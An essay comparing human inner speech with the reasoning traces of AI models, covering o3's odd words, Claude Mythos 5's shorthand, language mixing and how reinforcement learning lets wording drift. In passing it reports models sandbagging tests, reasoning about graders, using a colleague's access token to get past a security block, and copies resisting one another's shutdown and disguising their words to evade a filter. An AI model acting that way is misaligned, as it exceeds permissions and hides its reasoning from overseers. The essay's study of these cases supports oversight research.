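Suppose someone solves a problem in three seconds, reports ten clipped words of inner speech, and expands them into a 200-word explanation. Counting the clipped words gives a rate of 200 words a minute, about as fast as quick conversation, while counting the words in the explanation gives 4,000.

The figure of 67 words a second compares how long people took to think of something with how long it would take to explain, so it doesn't mean that they silently pronounce 67 words each second. People can make an explanation longer without having had any more words in mind. If part of the thinking was wordless, as in Abigail's case, the calculation still counts it as words. The muscle recordings can show that someone was probably talking silently, but they can't confirm either word count.

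Even if inner speech were timed accurately, its speed wouldn't prove that people were abbreviating. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, found that people produce even full sentences faster silently than aloud, and attributed the difference to the time it takes to move the tongue and lips. The participants timed themselves, and the researchers say physical measurements are needed to check the results.

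People may also misjudge the speed of their inner speech. One of Hurlburt's participants thought "What a jerk! I hope I never see that idiot again!" in the time it took to slam a book shut. The pace felt to him like normal speech. If the slam took half a second, he thought those 11 words at a rate of 1,320 a minute.

### People who report little or no inner speech

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. According to Scientific American, the two groups came from roughly the bottom and top fifths of 1,037 questionnaire respondents. Those who reported little inner speech did worse on a test of memory for words and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed.

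This is some evidence that questionnaires pick up real differences in how much people talk to themselves, despite Hurlburt's doubts. It doesn't show whether they use full sentences. In a 2026 encyclopedia entry, Fernyhough says that some people probably have no inner speech, but that current methods probably can't identify them.

### Objections to Vygotsky's account

Gregory objects to both Vygotsky's evidence and his conclusions. In the second chapter of his book, Vygotsky says that adults who think aloud while solving a problem sound strikingly like children using private speech. He credits an experiment of Watson's, but the passages he most likely meant contain only general observations and a guess that inner speech would be abbreviated. Vygotsky also claims that private and inner speech serve the same function, citing a paper that is barely over a page long and doesn't give the children's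 ages. He was dying of tuberculosis as he wrote, and many of his references are missing or incomplete.

Gregory accepts that later researchers have generally supported Vygotsky's account of how private speech rises and falls. His main objection is that Vygotsky didn't separate the claim that inner speech replaces private speech as children grow up from the claim that inner speech is a silent kind of speech. Gregory points out that inner speech might instead be imagined speech, which isn't a kind of speech, just as imagining a swim isn't a kind of swimming. Imagined speech could still replace private speech at the same age and serve the same purpose, so Vygotsky's evidence can't rule this out.

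Gregory's argument succeeds against the second claim, but it does little to weaken the idea that inner speech is abbreviated, because people can imagine saying "Fits" as easily as "This piece fits." Fernyhough doesn't think that inner speech is just ordinary speech without the sound.

Other critics argue that inner speech can't come from private speech, because children can hold the sounds of words in mind, possibly as young as 18 months, before they start talking to themselves. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough reply that Vygotsky wanted to explain how children come to use language to direct themselves, and that children might be able to produce words silently long before they use them that way.

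### What can be compared with a reasoning trace

Borghi and Fernyhough (2023), in *Concepts, abstractness and inner speech*, treat expanded and condensed inner speech as varieties that people use flexibly. This is more cautious than Vygotsky's claim that inner speech is always predicative, and it fits the evidence better. Anyone comparing inner speech with reasoning traces can safely assume that some people's inner speech is sometimes condensed, but not that condensed speech is the normal form or that everyone has it.

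There is even less evidence for private word meanings. None of the four features in the questionnaire results is about meaning, and Hurlburt and colleagues found that people generally use the same kinds of words silently as they do aloud. They did find a few words that had lost all meaning. One student, who had been reading his astronomy notes, was repeating "H e Flare" to himself purely as a sound. Another participant was silently saying "37" without knowing what it referred to.

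In *The varieties of inner speech questionnaire* (2018), Alderson-Day, Mitrenga and colleagues revised the questionnaire and called inner speech "hard to measure empirically." Researchers can count the missing grammatical subjects in a model's trace, but they have no reliable figure from people's inner speech for comparison.

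## What do the unusual reasoning traces look like, and in which models?

The strangest published reasoning traces come from OpenAI's o3, which sometimes repeated words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" where they made no obvious sense. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sometimes wrote a dense shorthand full of symbols, and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex put foreign words into English sentences. All three models also write ordinary English, sometimes within the same trace.

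| Model | Reported in | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | September 2025 | Odd words, often repeated | "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Blocks of dots | Sixteen dots in a row |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Words in non-Latin scripts | OpenAI quotes none |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Invented shorthand, symbols and emojis | "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" |

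### o3's odd vocabulary

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The main evidence about its language comes from a September 2025 paper on anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. 1a3orn reproduces several excerpts from the paper in which o3 considers whether to do badly on a test on purpose. Three words that o3 uses often show how much the oddness of its language varies.

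The mildest example is o3 writing that it wanted "to appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might be checking on it. 1a3orn calls this use of the word slightly idiosyncratic. One reader thought it sounded religious, as if o3 meant supernatural beings. Another replied that it just means someone who might read the trace, which seems right. The sentence is easy to understand, so "watchers" on its own is weak evidence of semantic drift.

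"Disclaim" is harder to understand. In ordinary English the verb takes an object, as in "disclaim responsibility", but o3 often used it without one, as in "they can compute disclaim". It also turned the noun "vantage" into a verb, and one passage runs "they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim" before repeating these words more than ten times. Reading "disclaim" as something like "deny having done it" doesn't fit "compute disclaim" very well. To show that the word had taken on a new meaning, someone would have to find a sense that fits most of its uses.

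It is difficult even to guess what "overshadow" means. One excerpt reads, "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade." 1a3orn finds it hard to imagine that this is thought at all. It looks more like degenerate text than semantic drift, although the two are hard to tell apart from the outside, since a sentence in a language nobody else knows would also look like nonsense.

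o3 could also go straight from this sort of text back to plain English. After the run of "escalate" and "vantage", it wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then stated clearly that it had withheld its ability on purpose. So a monitor reading the whole trace would have learned the main point, even if the passage in the middle meant nothing to it.

### How often o3 used these words

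Because a few startling excerpts could misrepresent a model that usually writes normally, the anti-scheming paper compared word frequencies in o3's traces with those in web text from around 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces. In most cases, the paper also printed randomly selected examples next to the hand-picked ones.

Because "overshadow" is rare on the web, even a ratio this large can leave it a small part of what o3 wrote. If it occurred once in ten million words of web text, for example, making it 60,000 times as common would bring it to six in every thousand words, which is frequent enough for a reader to notice. The ratio also can't show whether the word was spread over many traces or concentrated in a few. A single loop that repeats "overshadow" fifty times raises the average as much as fifty traces that each use it once.

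A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog gives an absolute rate for another odd word, "Redwood". In alignment tests, its highest rate was 0.35 occurrences per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or about one every 2,900 tokens.

o3 used the odd words more often when answering GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in the tests for scheming. If the words were a secret code for hiding bad intentions, they should have been more common in the scheming tests. The comparison makes that explanation less likely, but it isn't conclusive because the two sets of questions differ in other ways. It also shows that the vocabulary wasn't just a reaction to being asked about deception.

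### Other OpenAI models

Some of o3's vocabulary turned up in later models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain "marinade" and "illusions". The GPT-5 excerpts also contain long stretches of dots. A reader commenting on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, and concluded that the dots probably weren't a count of anything. But METR had removed some dots to save space, and the missing ones could have followed a different pattern.

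*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 paper, includes two traces from GPT-5.2, and neither contains any of these words. OpenAI may have changed something, or these two traces may just be unremarkable. Two traces are too few to tell, especially since o3 also wrote plenty of normal sentences.

### Foreign words in English sentences

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was already mixing languages in early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes that newer model and the tests it went through, gives figures for the same behavior. Apollo Research tested a nearly finished version of the model and measured the share of its reasoning tokens that were in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Cyrillic.

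| Model | Reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 (a version labelled Robin Alpha) | 0.012% |

The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times the rate for GPT-5 but still low. A 2,000-token trace would contain about 11 foreign-word tokens on average. Many traces probably contain none, because Apollo found that foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in repetitive loops.

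Apollo also reports that the foreign words often made sense in context, so a translator could replace them with their English equivalents. They hinder a reader much less than "overshadow" does.

The measure probably misses some language mixing. Spanish, German and Vietnamese use the Latin alphabet, so a trace could switch to any of them without raising the figure. The figure could also be too high if Apollo counted Greek letters in formulas, so the large difference between the models is more informative than the exact percentages.

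While looking into apparent tampering with some experiment files, Claude Mythos 5 wrote ".bak证明 original dead=7". The Chinese word means "prove", and ".bak" is a common extension for backup files, so the phrase seems to mean that the backup file proves the original count was seven. Anthropic describes this passage as strange and seemingly corrupted, but the Chinese word fits the sentence in both meaning and position.

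### The shorthand of Claude Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is limited to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026) describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of the company's earlier models. It usually takes the form of "dense, jargon-filled, or telegraphic writing", and on rare occasions it is almost completely illegible.

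Anthropic found the worst passages when it reviewed the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. Older Claude models summarised them and flagged anything surprising, and researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning in a few training environments (the simulated tasks on which the model practises). This reasoning appeared when the model worked on a task for a long time and included invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

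One of these environments was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in understandable language, but in most long attempts its writing gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic prints part of one attempt, which it calls an extreme example. The excerpt is a solid block of card symbols, arrows, capital letters and skulls, with hyphens replacing most of the spaces.

Part of it can still be worked out. Anthropic doesn't name the game, but the moves fit FreeCell, a kind of solitaire in which the player sorts cards into columns and can set single cards aside in spaces called cells. FreeCell usually has four cells, but this puzzle seems to have three. Anthropic provides no key, so the meanings in this table are guesses based on FreeCell's rules.

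| Fragment | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "{6♠ 9♥}+1" | The six of spades and the nine of hearts are in cells, and one cell is free |
| "9♦8♠→10♣-✓-no-cell" | The nine of diamonds and eight of spades can go onto the ten of clubs without using a cell |
| "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" | The eight of hearts needs a cell, but the cells are full |
| "chunk-cap-=-1" | The player can move only one card at a time |

The last fragment follows from the rules of FreeCell, where the number of cards a player can move together depends on how many cells are empty. The limit is normally four cards with three empty cells and one card with none, and both numbers are correct in the transcript. So the model was still reasoning about the game, at least in these lines.

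Some of the jargon is also fairly easy to guess. A card "drains" when it leaves its cell, and its "seat" seems to be the card it can go on top of. A skull probably marks a dead end. "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER" presumably means the jack of diamonds has become the main problem. These are new senses of ordinary words, but a person might come up with these metaphors too.

The whole plan is hard to follow even for a reader who can decode each fragment, because the excerpt doesn't include the layout of the cards and the model takes up and drops several plans without warning. Someone who had watched the game from the start would find the passage much easier.

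The passage is also only partly compressed. It leaves out most of the grammar, but it contains rows of skulls, a German swear word ("verdammt") and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH", none of which adds any information about the cards. The hyphens between the words may use up tokens too, so the passage may have saved less space than it seems to.

This one transcript contains all four kinds of departure from plain prose: clipped notation, ordinary words used in new senses, a German word and, in places, a string of repeated letters that may mean nothing.

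### Back to ordinary prose

Anthropic reports that the model typically returns to a more normal style shortly before it replies to a person or makes a tool call (a request to run a program or look something up). A user who sees only the reply would therefore not know what the reasoning looked like. The switch also shows that the model could still write ordinary English after an illegible passage.

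Mythos 5 also wrote readable traces during much of its other work, including a simulated test in which it behaved badly. Anthropic asked it to submit a code change, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. The model found another employee's access token, noted that using it was ethically questionable, and wrote, "Actually, wait. Should I be doing this?" It then used the token anyway.

To compare models, Anthropic had an AI investigator run about 2,900 sessions with each one, based on about 1,450 scenarios. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, then scored the transcripts on several dozen features, including "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as thinking text that is unlike a human's and difficult to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this feature than Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

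These scores are better evidence than a striking excerpt because all the models went through the same scenarios. But Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend heavily on its choice of scenarios, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user's request would lead to an illegible trace. The judge was also another Claude model, which may be better than a person at reading Claude's shorthand. In that case, people would find the traces harder to read than the scores indicate.

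A separate score measures unfaithful thinking, which Anthropic defines as thinking that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's visible output. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much better than Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning was easier to read. By this measure, Mythos 5's reasoning had become harder to read without becoming more misleading.

People who tried the model before its release also complained about dense, hard-to-follow writing and said it explained its work less as it went. Their complaints don't seem to be limited to the reasoning traces. The density may have spread from the traces to the text that users see, or a general change in how the model writes may have made both dense.

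### A deliberately disguised vocabulary

In all these cases, the unusual language seems to have developed without any stated aim of being hard to read. Anthropic also describes one case in which copies of Mythos 5 deliberately disguised their words. It had set the copies to work on mathematics problems, and some of them accidentally shared the same files and computing resources. These copies began shutting down one another's programs and trying to protect their own.

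Some of the copies wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords and stopping their programs when it found one. They decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" to evade it. Anthropic doesn't print the vocabulary, so it isn't clear how easily a person could have understood it.

Anthropic observed this kind of conflict between agents only once, and a faulty setup caused it. It differs from o3's "overshadow" because the copies gave a reason for changing their words, in language that Anthropic could understand through its monitoring. Anyone reading the trace from the beginning would have known that the later words were a disguise.

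### Models that write closer to ordinary English

In 2025, Claude models had a reputation for unusually readable traces. Jose tested 14 models and found that those trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning, except Claude, often wrote illegible text. In the discussion of 1a3orn's post that October, he said that DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4 produced illegible traces, as did Alibaba's QwQ to a lesser extent. As far as he knew, only Anthropic's models didn't produce them.

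Mythos 5 has made that generalisation out of date, and the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller new model, is also harder to read. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes a passage from the card that describes some increase in illegible thinking compared with other recent models. Most of this thinking was not fully inscrutable, but as with Mythos Preview there were "occasional instances of highly-compressed reasoning".

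The recent Claude models' reasoning traces seem to differ in kind from o3's. Anthropic mostly describes clipped, technical writing that a patient reader might expand, with the card puzzle as the most extreme example. It has not reported words like "disclaim" and "illusions" recurring across traces on unrelated subjects, as they do in o3's.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July, doesn't cover how readable the model's reasoning is, although the summary for Mythos 5 did. An executive summary includes only selected results, so the omission isn't evidence that the reasoning became clearer.

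*Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* describes the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as especially structured and legible. This impression was never measured, and it can't be checked now that the traces are no longer public. Jose guessed that Gemini's traces were sometimes illegible too, and was willing to bet on it.

Readers disagree most about DeepSeek-R1. Jose's measurements put it among the least legible models, while some people who have used it extensively say its traces are usually perfectly readable and much less strange than o3's. Both could be right if R1 writes clearly on everyday requests but not on the kind of question Jose used. One commenter on 1a3orn's post thought that the original R1 became incoherent when a conversation seemed to upset it, and that an updated version did so less.

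Other companies have seen unreadable text too. A second commenter quotes Meta's report on CWM, a model for writing code, which mentions that gibberish could become more common late in reinforcement learning. The commenter found it funny that Meta mentioned this only in passing.

Capability doesn't seem to explain these differences. Anthropic says Mythos 5, released more than a year after o3, is the most capable model it has trained, yet most of the model's reported shorthand is easier to interpret than o3's loops. A company's training methods probably matter more, which would also explain why o3's words reappeared in GPT-5.

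### What outsiders cannot see

Comparing companies is difficult because most traces are hidden. Apollo Research could count the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning because OpenAI had given it access, and the UK AI Security Institute had full access to Mythos 5's reasoning for its own tests. Ordinary users usually get a summary or nothing. Another model typically writes the summary in clean prose, which would hide the features that make a trace unusual.

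Companies also show less of their models' reasoning than they used to. Google once showed Gemini's traces in full and now shows summaries. According to *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic said in 2025 that it usually shared the full trace for Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A secondary account, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, reports that Opus 4.7 leaves out its thinking by default and that developers who ask for it get a summary. If so, readers who formed their opinion of Claude's traces from the 2025 models can't check whether it holds for Opus 4.7.

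Summaries can hide strange passages, but published excerpts make them seem more common than they are, because companies and researchers tend to print the strangest ones. Anthropic says that its card puzzle is an extreme case. A reader who knew Mythos 5 only from that transcript would expect its reasoning to be illegible most of the time.

Even with a full trace, readers can't tell whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look readable. One participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's post suspected Anthropic of doing this, because Claude's traces seemed unusually normal. Anthropic says that technical errors accidentally exposed Mythos 5's reasoning text to direct supervision in a small fraction of training episodes. The supervision may not have made the traces clearer, since they became harder to read than those of earlier models. Still, because such exposure can happen,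 nobody can assume that a company's traces show what a model writes when its developer leaves the reasoning alone.

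## Why can the language of a trace drift during reinforcement learning?

The language of a trace can drift because outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whatever wording led to it. Pretraining teaches a model to write the way people do, but later training doesn't have to preserve this. Researchers disagree about how far the wording drifts when developers do nothing to limit it. The question is hard to settle because most developers probably do limit it, sometimes by accident.

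### Why traces start out readable

Pretraining leads a model to use words as people do, because that helps it predict what people write. For example, it needs some grasp of what programmers mean by "date" to predict that "The function returns the date as" is more likely to continue with "text" than with "soup". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes this explanation from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, who call the result a "natural language prior". A model with this prior should use the words in its trace to mean roughly what people mean by them.

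The argument holds only if developers trained the text to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and did little training towards anything else. Training that pushes directly against human usage does more damage than training that neither rewards nor penalizes it.

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how the trace is worded. A model that wrote "garden" to mean "convert" would do badly in pretraining, because people almost never use the word that way. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, it would lose no reward as long as it also read "garden" as "convert". The same network writes and reads the trace, so how it uses a word and how it interprets it can change together, without another reader having to learn the new meaning.

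### What a reward for the right answer reinforces

Useless wording can become more common under, for example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's training method. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers a question five times and gets it right twice, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Every token in a correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22. Every token in a wrong response gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82.

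If a correct response contains the step that solved the problem, followed by "marinade marinade", the step and the two stray words each get +1.22. The total push on a stray word depends only on which responses contain it.

| Where the stray word occurs (once in each) | Sum of its advantages |
|---|---|
| One correct response | +1.22 |
| Both correct responses and one wrong one | +1.63 |
| One wrong response | −0.82 |
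| All five responses | 0 |

These sums are only a rough guide, because the size of each change also depends on how probable the word already was. But they show that a word unrelated to success is not pushed up or down on average. If it appears in one of the five responses at random, it has a 40% chance of +1.22 and a 60% chance of −0.82, which average to zero.

Random changes in wording can add up during training even if they average zero, just as someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right can end up a long way from where they started. Training also favours words that tend to follow good reasoning, even if deleting them would change nothing, because they appear in correct responses more often than in wrong ones.

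### The penalty for moving too far

DeepSeek's method also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a saved copy from earlier in training. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each response, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the penalty as

penalty = *q* − ln *q* − 1

where *q* is the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. If the two models agree, *q* is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the current model has become ten times as likely to produce the response, *q* is 0.1 and the penalty is about 1.40.

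DeepSeek multiplied this penalty by 0.001, which leaves 0.0014, compared with an advantage of 1.22. The pull is therefore very weak, but it always points back towards the reference model, while the pushes on an irrelevant word tend to cancel out.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps during R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of training. The penalty therefore kept the model close to a recent version of itself, rather than to the pretrained model that had learned from human text, so it could slow a gradual change in wording but not reverse it.

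A reader of 1a3orn's typology of strange traces argued that such penalties make aimless drift unlikely, but acknowledged that developers may occasionally replace the reference model. The reader also doubted that staying close to human text would guarantee a meaningful trace. In a standard exercise, researchers train a program to land a simulated spacecraft, starting from random behaviour. If a similar penalty keeps the program close to that starting behaviour, it may keep firing its rockets at random after landing. A language model might likewise keep producing human-sounding words that no longer serve a purpose.

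### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

R1-Zero is the best-documented case of a model whose developer put no constraints on the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover, so it rewarded only correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

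DeepSeek suggests that the mixing came from the pretrained model, whose training data were mostly in Chinese and English. This would explain why the second language was Chinese rather than another language. It doesn't explain why the model switched languages partway through a trace, although the reward did nothing to discourage switching.

Pressure to be brief can't easily explain the language mixing either. R1-Zero's reward had no length penalty, only a cap of 32,768 tokens on each response, which DeepSeek later doubled. Its traces grew longer throughout training.

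Some of the conversational traces on which DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 came from R1-Zero itself, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), after DeepSeek had filtered them and human annotators had corrected them. The next stage was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The language reward is the fraction of a trace's words that are in the target language. If the target is English and 160 of a trace's 200 words are English, the language reward is 0.8. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward, and its effect depends on how hard the question is.

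Suppose again that two of five responses are correct. One correct response is 80% English, and the other four responses are entirely in English. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all five, the total rewards are 2, 1.8, 1, 1 and 1. The correct English response gets an advantage of +1.44, the correct mixed response gets +0.99, and each wrong one gets −0.81. Training still makes the mixed response more probable, but less strongly than the correct English one.

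If all five responses are correct but one mixes languages, the totals are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1.8. The English responses each get +0.5, and the mixed one gets −2. Language is now the only difference between the responses, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. The language reward should therefore have most of its effect on questions the model already answers reliably.

The language reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so it discourages language mixing but not semantic drift. "I will garden the date" scores 1 because every word is English, and so does a string of English words with no grammar.

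DeepSeek compared training with and without the language reward and reported that the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. The company accepted this because people prefer readable traces.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (maths) | CNMO 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| R1 after the first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
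| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The finished R1 was better than R1-Zero at programming but still behind it on CNMO and GPQA. These differences don't measure how much readability lowers performance, because DeepSeek changed several things between stages. DeepSeek blames the large drop after the first fine-tuning on having too few examples.

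1a3orn argues that if the wording of traces drifted at random, forcing a model back into ordinary language shouldn't reduce its performance. DeepSeek found that it did, which suggests that the mixed text was of some use, though not that R1-Zero had invented a better language. DeepSeek thinks the model may reason better in the two languages it knows best. In a later post, *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn adds that a model that copied a bilingual person's shorthand word for word would also score lower for language, and might also perform worse without the shorthand.

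The remedy did not eliminate language mixing. DeepSeek still saw it in the last stage of R1's training, particularly when the questions were in several languages, and warned that R1 might reason in English about a question asked in another language.

### Where the odd words could come from

Mixing two languages that a model already knows is a fairly small step, but o3's unusual vocabulary needs more explanation. Training may have reinforced the odd words because they happened to accompany good reasoning. GRPO does not check whether the words contributed to that reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears red socks to every important game.

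Meta gives a similar explanation for the gibberish in CWM, its coding model. Gibberish usually earns lower rewards and becomes rarer at first, but it can spread later, when some responses that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially in long programming tasks, where only a few of a response's many tokens decide the result.

Another possibility is that the language drifts because nothing corrects it. 1a3orn suggests that if a few hundred people spent four centuries on an island without visitors, their language would change without necessarily suiting the island any better. Unlike in the red socks example, the new words don't have to occur alongside success, as long as they do no harm.

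A model may also inherit odd words from an earlier one. Before reinforcement learning, developers often give a pretrained model further training, called midtraining, on data that can include its predecessor's traces. 1a3orn thinks this stage largely determines the style of a model's reasoning, and guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces to save time. That would explain why "marinade" and "illusions" appear in the traces of both o3 and the GPT-5 models.

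Another participant in the discussion asked why OpenAI wouldn't simply remove the strange traces first. This participant suggested that OpenAI may have tried, but that nearly every o3 trace has something odd in it, which left no clean set to keep. The models may also come from the same pretrained model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation. R1 shows that a developer can reuse an earlier model's traces without keeping all their faults, at least if it pays people to correct them.

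The repetitive loops in o3's traces may have come from its safety training, which included fine-tuning directly on reasoning traces. Bronson Schoen, who according to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* has seen o3's traces from various stages of training, says that loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer before the safety training. He found this surprising, since one might expect fine-tuning on the traces to make them tidier. He doesn't explain how it could have produced the loops.

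If he is right, the loops are poor evidence about what outcome-based training does by itself. Better evidence comes from o3's traces before its safety training, which had fewer loops but already used some words strangely.

### Words that changed their sense while o3 was training

Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied that earlier period in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. Metagaming is their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or watch the model when the task's scenario doesn't include any grading or watching. For example, a model asked to repair a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits the code.

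The model metagamed more as its training went on. In alignment tests, the share of traces in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no alignment tests. Longer traces can't explain the increase, because in a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

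The model's use of some words for graders and observers also changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five tests across successive versions of the model. The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

This is easy to miss with a word like "scoreboard", which in a game may simply mean the display that shows the score. If the model comes to use it for whatever is grading the model, a sentence such as "This will look bad on the scoreboard" is still good English, but a reader who thinks only of the game will misunderstand it. OpenAI found these words only through extensive manual review. "Disclaim" and "illusions" were much easier to spot because they stood out in a comparison with ordinary web text.

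The model also came to use "Redwood", a name that presumably comes from Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

This is the clearest published evidence of semantic drift during training, because it follows the same words through one training run. But the model also reasoned about graders more as training progressed, and "watchers" is a natural word for people who are watching, so part of the change may be in the subject of the reasoning rather than in what the word meant. "Aggregator" is better evidence of drift because it is a stranger name for a grader. OpenAI chose the five tests largely for technical reasons and gives this breakdown only for o3, although it says that newer models have also metagamed more during training.

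Safety training then reduced metagaming in one test and increased it in another. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of traces to 2.7%, and falsification and other bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model would deliberately perform badly to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model in the log test had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing about them.

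### Is drift the default?

In 2026, Schoen argued with two pseudonymous writers, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, about what these findings mean for other models. Much of the argument took place in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*.

Schoen thinks that outcome-based reinforcement learning produces significant semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. He cites o3's changing words, CWM's gibberish, and R1-Zero's unreadable traces, and notes that human languages drift when their speakers are isolated. He doesn't claim that models invent whole new languages, or that drift is unavoidable. He thinks countermeasures that take little effort probably exist, but that companies may not be disciplined enough to use them.

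One participant compared o3's traces from before its safety training to notes someone types on their phone in a shorthand they have developed over the years and nobody else could read.

nostalgebraist thinks that o3 is the exception. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other developers write much closer to ordinary English, including some that are more capable than o3 or probably had far more reinforcement learning. If strange language were the usual result, one of them should have arrived at it by following a simple recipe and not worrying about legibility. R1-Zero's developer did more or less that, and nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much easier to read than o3's. On this view, the legibility of a trace depends on untidy details of the training and on the style the model starts with.

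1a3orn mostly agrees, and regards o3's repetitions as closer to a bug that better training would remove. If the GPT-5 models learned from o3's traces, their odd words are also not independent evidence. 1a3orn says that children could quickly invent stranger jargon than "watchers". Schoen replies that this misdescribes the findings, since several words changed what they referred to.

Some text that looks like drift may come straight from human writing. In one trace that 1a3orn discusses, the model wrote the nonsensical 也不知到 where it evidently meant 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from people who do. This is good evidence about the occasional Chinese in such traces, but it doesn't explain how "scoreboard" came to mean a grader.

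nostalgebraist's main objection is that Schoen's view may not rule anything out. If a model's traces are illegible, Schoen can count them in favour of his view. If they are legible, he can say that the developer must have used countermeasures, which outsiders usually can't check. nostalgebraist says that Schoen has treated R1 both ways, first citing a study by Jose that found its traces illegible, and then, when others called them readable, pointing to the fine-tuning and language reward that DeepSeek had used.

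Schoen answers that both statements about R1 can be true, since R1-Zero was bad enough for DeepSeek to intervene and R1 still had some problems afterwards. But Jose's scores suggest that the intervention achieved little. R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30, where higher means less legible. nostalgebraist, who brought up these scores, doubts Jose's result for R1, so they aren't strong evidence for either side.

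The objection works well against using released models as evidence for Schoen's view. It is weaker against the view itself, which is a prediction about training runs in which the developer leaves the traces alone. Someone could test that prediction by training a model this way, saving copies during training, and checking whether its words change meaning. The study of o3 comes close to this test and did find a change. nostalgebraist's own view is also hard to refute, because untidy details of training could explain almost any result.

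R1-Zero and o3 before its safety training are the published cases closest to training without countermeasures. The language of both departed from ordinary prose, but R1-Zero is known mainly for mixing languages and o3 for using words in odd senses. These cases show that such departures can happen without anyone aiming for them, but two models are too few to establish how large the departures usually are.

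### When graders saw the traces by accident

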